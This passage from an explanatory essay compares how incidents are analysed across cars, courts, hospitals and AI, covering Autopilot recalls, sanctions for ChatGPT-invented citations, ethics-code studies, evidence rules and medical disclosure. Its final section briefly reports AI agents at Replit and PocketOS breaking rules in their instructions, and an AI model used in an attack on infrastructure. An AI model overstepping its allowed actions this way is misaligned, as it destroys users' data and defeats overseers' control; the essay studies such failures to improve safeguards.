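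The test is better evidence than the crashes because it compared old and new software under the same condition, though a narrow one. Nobody can tell whether 20 crashes is a high number without knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot, and even a good repair would leave some crashes. No outcome of the inquiry had been reported by early December 2026, almost three years after the recall. George McGee's car had also warned him repeatedly, which is a reason to doubt that more warnings would have been enough.

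### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts have punished the filing of AI-invented citations often enough to offer a rough test of whether punishment deters it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined them and their firm $5,000. As with Cruise, their conduct after the error counted heavily against them. The judge objected particularly to their standing by the cases after the court had questioned whether they existed.

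Lawyers kept filing invented citations after the case made headlines around the world. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It passed 100 entries in May 2025 and 500 that autumn. Charlotin said in 2025 that new cases had risen from about two a week to two or three a day.

Judges have responded with harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the bar authorities. The judge reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer cases to cite. That inference is too quick, because this count is no more a rate than those of the incident databases. It also depends on:

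- how many people use AI to write court documents
- how often judges and opponents check the citations
- how often a judge who finds a false one mentions it in a decision

All three have probably risen since 2023. An American Bar Association survey found that 30 per cent of lawyers were using AI in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Opponents now have good reason to look up every case. Many entries also involve people representing themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata* and do not risk losing a law licence.

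Sanctions could be working even while the number of filings with invented cases rises. Suppose that in one year litigants file 1,000 documents written with the help of AI, and judges find invented cases in 20 of them. Two years later litigants file 20,000, and judges find invented cases in 100. The count has multiplied by five, but the rate has fallen from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Sanctions might explain part of that fall, and so might better software. If judges had also become twice as likely to notice invented cases, the true improvement would be larger.

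Sanctions have not stopped people from citing invented cases, as the rising count shows. Researchers would have to check a random sample of filings from each year, or compare similar courts that punish differently, to find out whether sanctions reduce the practice. A simpler remedy would be for the court's filing system to look up each citation before accepting a document. Safety engineers would prefer this because it would catch an invented case whether or not the person filing it knew about the penalty. It would not catch a real case that the document misdescribes.

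### Codes of ethics and lessons from past incidents

Moral analysis has the least evidence behind it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read eleven short scenarios and said what they would do, some with the code in front of them and others without it. The two groups' decisions did not differ significantly.

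The experiment is a fair test of whether giving people a code changes what they decide that day. It is a much weaker test of moral analysis as a whole, which involves working through a particular case and the reasons of the people involved. The participants also faced no manager, deadline or bonus. A code might help an engineer who already has doubts refuse an instruction, but the experiment could not have detected that effect.

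Teaching with real incidents comes closer to moral analysis. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness of AI Harms*, had university students explore the database as part of a course on AI and society. Afterwards, the students had a better sense of how common and severe the harms are, and felt more urgency about safe design and accountability. But the study was small and qualitative, took place in a course about ethics, and recorded what students thought. It did not track whether they later built anything differently in their jobs.

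Ethicists could object that such studies test the wrong people. The ethicists' most consequential question is whether to carry on with an activity at all, and managers and governments decide that, not students reading scenarios. If a company had declined to test on public roads with one inattentive driver per car, there would have been no accident to count. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves moral analysis without a record of success that anyone could check.

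### Candour and liability

Engineers need people to say what went wrong, but lawyers can use those statements as evidence. American law handles this conflict differently depending on the kind of evidence.

A federal statute bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages from a transport accident. Courts and the agency apply this to the Board's own report, which contains its analysis and probable cause, but allow plaintiffs to use the investigators' factual reports. If Elaine Herzberg's family had gone to trial, the jurors could have seen the timeline from the car's sensors but not the Board's conclusion that Uber had an inadequate safety culture, which the family would have needed its own experts to establish. The bar lets the Board criticise a company without deciding a lawsuit, and gives companies less reason to dispute every sentence. It does not extend to criminal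 trials, so it did not protect Rafaela Vasquez.

Companies that publish their own postmortems have no comparable protection, and the rules that keep later repairs out of evidence protect them only in part. Federal courts exclude repairs as proof of negligence or defective design, but a plaintiff can use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant denies it. California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that it does not apply to strict liability, reasoning that a mass producer would be unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk more lawsuits just to keep evidence of a repair from a jury. The Raines are suing in a California court partly on strict liability, so they may be able to show the jury the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after Adam's death. Evidence of a Tesla update would face the stricter federal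 rule in the Miami court.

A company can also try to keep the whole inquiry secret by having its lawyers commission it. Privilege covers communications made to obtain legal advice and, with exceptions, documents prepared for a lawsuit. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers often direct the technical investigation, and tell the investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. These precautions protect the company in court but leave less information for the staff who have to prevent the next breach. The study is the most direct evidence here of legal analysis obstructing causal analysis, and data breaches resemble the attack on Hugging Face more than hospital errors do.

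English coroners have the opposite complaint. They must establish how a person died, and they were used to hospital reports that explained the cause. NHS England's newsletter *PSIRF and coronial processes*, which Viggers (2026) passed on to hospitals in *Newsletter guidance for healthcare providers on PSIRF and inquests*, tells coroners to stop expecting a root cause analysis. Hospitals must gather evidence for an inquest separately from evidence for learning. This separation protects candour, but bereaved families may have to wait for two inquiries, and a witness may have to describe the same death twice. *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, by HSSIB, England's national body for investigating safety in health care, reports that coroners' expectations can influence which kind of inquiry a hospital chooses.

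However, honesty need not increase liability. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the care had been at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to disclosure. But the figures are evidence against the common legal advice to say as little as possible. Cruise followed something like that advice, and its silence harmed the company more than the crash did.

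Lawsuits also help engineers by forcing companies to disclose facts they would not volunteer. The litigation over the Key Largo crash made George McGee's 23 Autosteer strikeouts public. American anaesthetists collected the files of closed malpractice claims for research. Tinker and colleagues (1989), in *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps*, reviewed more than a thousand of these claims and judged that extra monitors could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. No single hospital had seen enough cases to reach that conclusion. When a settlement keeps the files sealed, as Uber's with the Herzberg family did, engineers lose this benefit even if the victim is well compensated.

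### Which findings carry over to agents

The hospital evidence on weak solutions applies almost unchanged to AI agents. Adding another rule to an agent's instructions is like re-emphasising the sponge-counting policy, and the agents at Replit and PocketOS both broke such rules. Keeping dangerous credentials out of an agent's reach is like designing out the hazard in a hospital.

Training differs more between hospitals and AI developers. A hospital has to train each new surgeon, and surgeons gradually forget the lesson. A developer who retrains a model changes every copy at once, but the next model may not behave the same way, so the developer has to test the fix again at each release. Penalties also work differently, because a fine cannot deter software. It may persuade a company to give the software less access, but the malpractice studies suggest that companies may not respond strongly.

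The NTSB's pace is another problem. Four years is acceptable for a part that will fly for decades, but OpenAI releases new models within months, so a recommendation about one model would often arrive after that model had been replaced. Recommendations about permissions, monitoring or who can stop a test would stay useful longer, because those arrangements can remain in place when the model changes.

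Software updates make a remedy easy to deliver but don't ensure that it works, even in cars with no driver to warn. CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* mentions an NHTSA inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, that was opened after Waymo's robotaxis broke traffic rules around school buses. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing a software remedy in November 2025. This shows that the remedy was incomplete, but not that it made no difference, because the period since the remedy may be longer or the cars may have driven more miles in it.

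A developer who kept an agent's logs can rebuild the test environment, run the agent through the same task repeatedly, and measure how often each safeguard prevents the harm. A hospital cannot repeat an operation a thousand times, with and without a new protocol, to see how often the surgeon picks up the wrong lens. OpenAI did something similar to this agent testing when it estimated how far its ordinary controls would have reduced attacks on infrastructure. Outside investigators could do it too if companies gave them the model, but OpenAI did not give them the research model behind most of the attack.

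Such an experiment needs variations, or it will repeat the mistake of the hospital that guarded against its last wrong-lens operation but not against different ones. Railway's 48-hour delay protects a deleted volume but not records deleted from within it, so the experimenters should also give the agent a database password and see whether it empties the tables.
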